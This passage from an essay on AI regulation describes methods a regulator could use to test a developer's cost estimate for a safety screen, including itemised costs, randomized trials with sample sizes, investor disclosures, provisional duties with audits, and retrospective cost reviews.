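The simplest check is to make the developer break down its figure. Suppose the £300 million is £15 million for computing, £5 million for staff and £280 million for lost customers. The regulator can check the first two against invoices and payroll, then concentrate on the third. American law required this of car makers that tried to block a safety standard because of its cost. Harrington and colleagues suggest that agencies required by law to estimate the maximum cost should also publish a best estimate, and a regulator could ask developers for both.

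Leike's division of the alignment tax into performance, development and delay is the closest thing to a standard breakdown of safety costs in AI. These categories would also suit a developer's claim to a regulator, with a fourth for customers lost to refusals.

A developer can also test the screen by randomly assigning customers to a version of its product with or without it, then comparing refusals, cancellations and spending. If the chatbot already has a screen, the trial would compare that screen with the stricter one the regulator wants, so no one would be less protected than before.

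The size of the trial depends on what it measures. Suppose 1 per cent of conversations end in a refusal without the screen and 1.4 per cent with it. The developer needs about 11,600 conversations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That is a tiny share of a popular chatbot's daily traffic. Detecting a rise in monthly cancellations from 2 per cent of customers to 2.1 per cent would take about 315,000 customers in each group. A large company could run a trial that size, but a small one probably couldn't, so its estimate of lost customers would remain uncertain.

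Researchers have proposed parts of this for AI. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, and Yoon and colleagues point out that developers keep versions of their models without safety training, which would allow this comparison. Anthropic has published scores for the same model with looser and tighter safeguards. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up "regulatory sandboxes", in which developers try out systems under a regulator's supervision. A sandbox could produce cost figures as well as safety results. To keep developers from choosing favourable tests, the regulator would have to fix the tests and the groups of users in advance, and include the specialists whom the safeguard affects most.

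A regulator can also compare the claim with what the developer tells customers and investors. Neither HSE's checklist nor ONR's guide includes this check, perhaps because factories rarely advertise the cost of their machine guards, but AI developers do advertise their safeguards. Contracts that promise business customers a low refusal rate are better evidence than advertising, because the developer has to pay if it breaks them. Statements to investors are also useful, since a company can face legal action for misleading them. If a developer tells a regulator that a screen will cost £300 million a year but doesn't mention this to investors, it should be able to explain why. It may have a good reason, for instance that it expects to defeat the proposal or that the amount is small compared with its revenue.

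When the other checks leave the regulator unsure, it can impose the duty provisionally and audit the cost later. Requiring the screen for a year would give it real bills, refusal rates and cancellations to examine, which analysis beforehand cannot provide. If it instead accepts the £300 million estimate and drops the screen, nobody will learn what the screen would have cost, and the developer can use the same figure next time. ONR's guide similarly suggests that a duty holder might adopt a quick, simple measure early while it works on a fuller one.

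If the screen really does cost £300 million, a provisional duty makes the developer spend £100 million more in that year than the law should have required, and some of the customers it loses won't come back. The audit can also overstate or understate the cost. A developer that wants the duty to lapse has a reason to charge unrelated work to the screen, so the auditor needs records of staffing, computing and cancellations from before the duty began. Once the developer has built the screen, only the running cost remains, and an auditor who counted that alone would understate the screen's full cost, much as the permit price left out the cost of the scrubbers.

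Regulators could also publish a review of what each rule cost. Fraas and colleagues examined 28 studies of 13 large EPA rules and found that few of the studies established a rule's total cost. Most of the good data came from power stations, where government agencies collect figures for individual boilers. Fraas and colleagues recommend that an agency plan the review when it adopts the rule, including what to measure, how, and which data it will need. In 2019 Senators Lankford and Sinema introduced a bill that would have required such plans for major American rules.

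The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to evaluate the law and report at intervals, with particular attention to matters such as national regulators' resources and the penalties they impose. It doesn't require anyone to compare compliance costs with the 2021 forecasts. An AI regulator that wanted to compare actual costs with forecasts would have to start collecting data before its rule took effect, because developers change their safeguards too often for anyone to reconstruct the starting point later.

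The review should record how firms complied as well as what they spent. Fraas and colleagues found that for nearly 70 per cent of the rules, firms complied in ways substantially different from those EPA expected. If an AI regulator predicted the cost of a separate filter but developers instead trained their models to refuse, the total might match the forecast by coincidence, and the regulator would learn nothing about what filters cost.

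With enough reviews, a regulator could replace the assumptions in the worked example with measurements. For each rule, it would divide the developer's claim by the audited cost, and the typical ratio would show how much developers overstate costs. If the ratios varied as much as assumed in the example, the regulator could estimate the typical overstatement to within a factor of about 1.6 with twelve reviews, and about 1.25 with 50.
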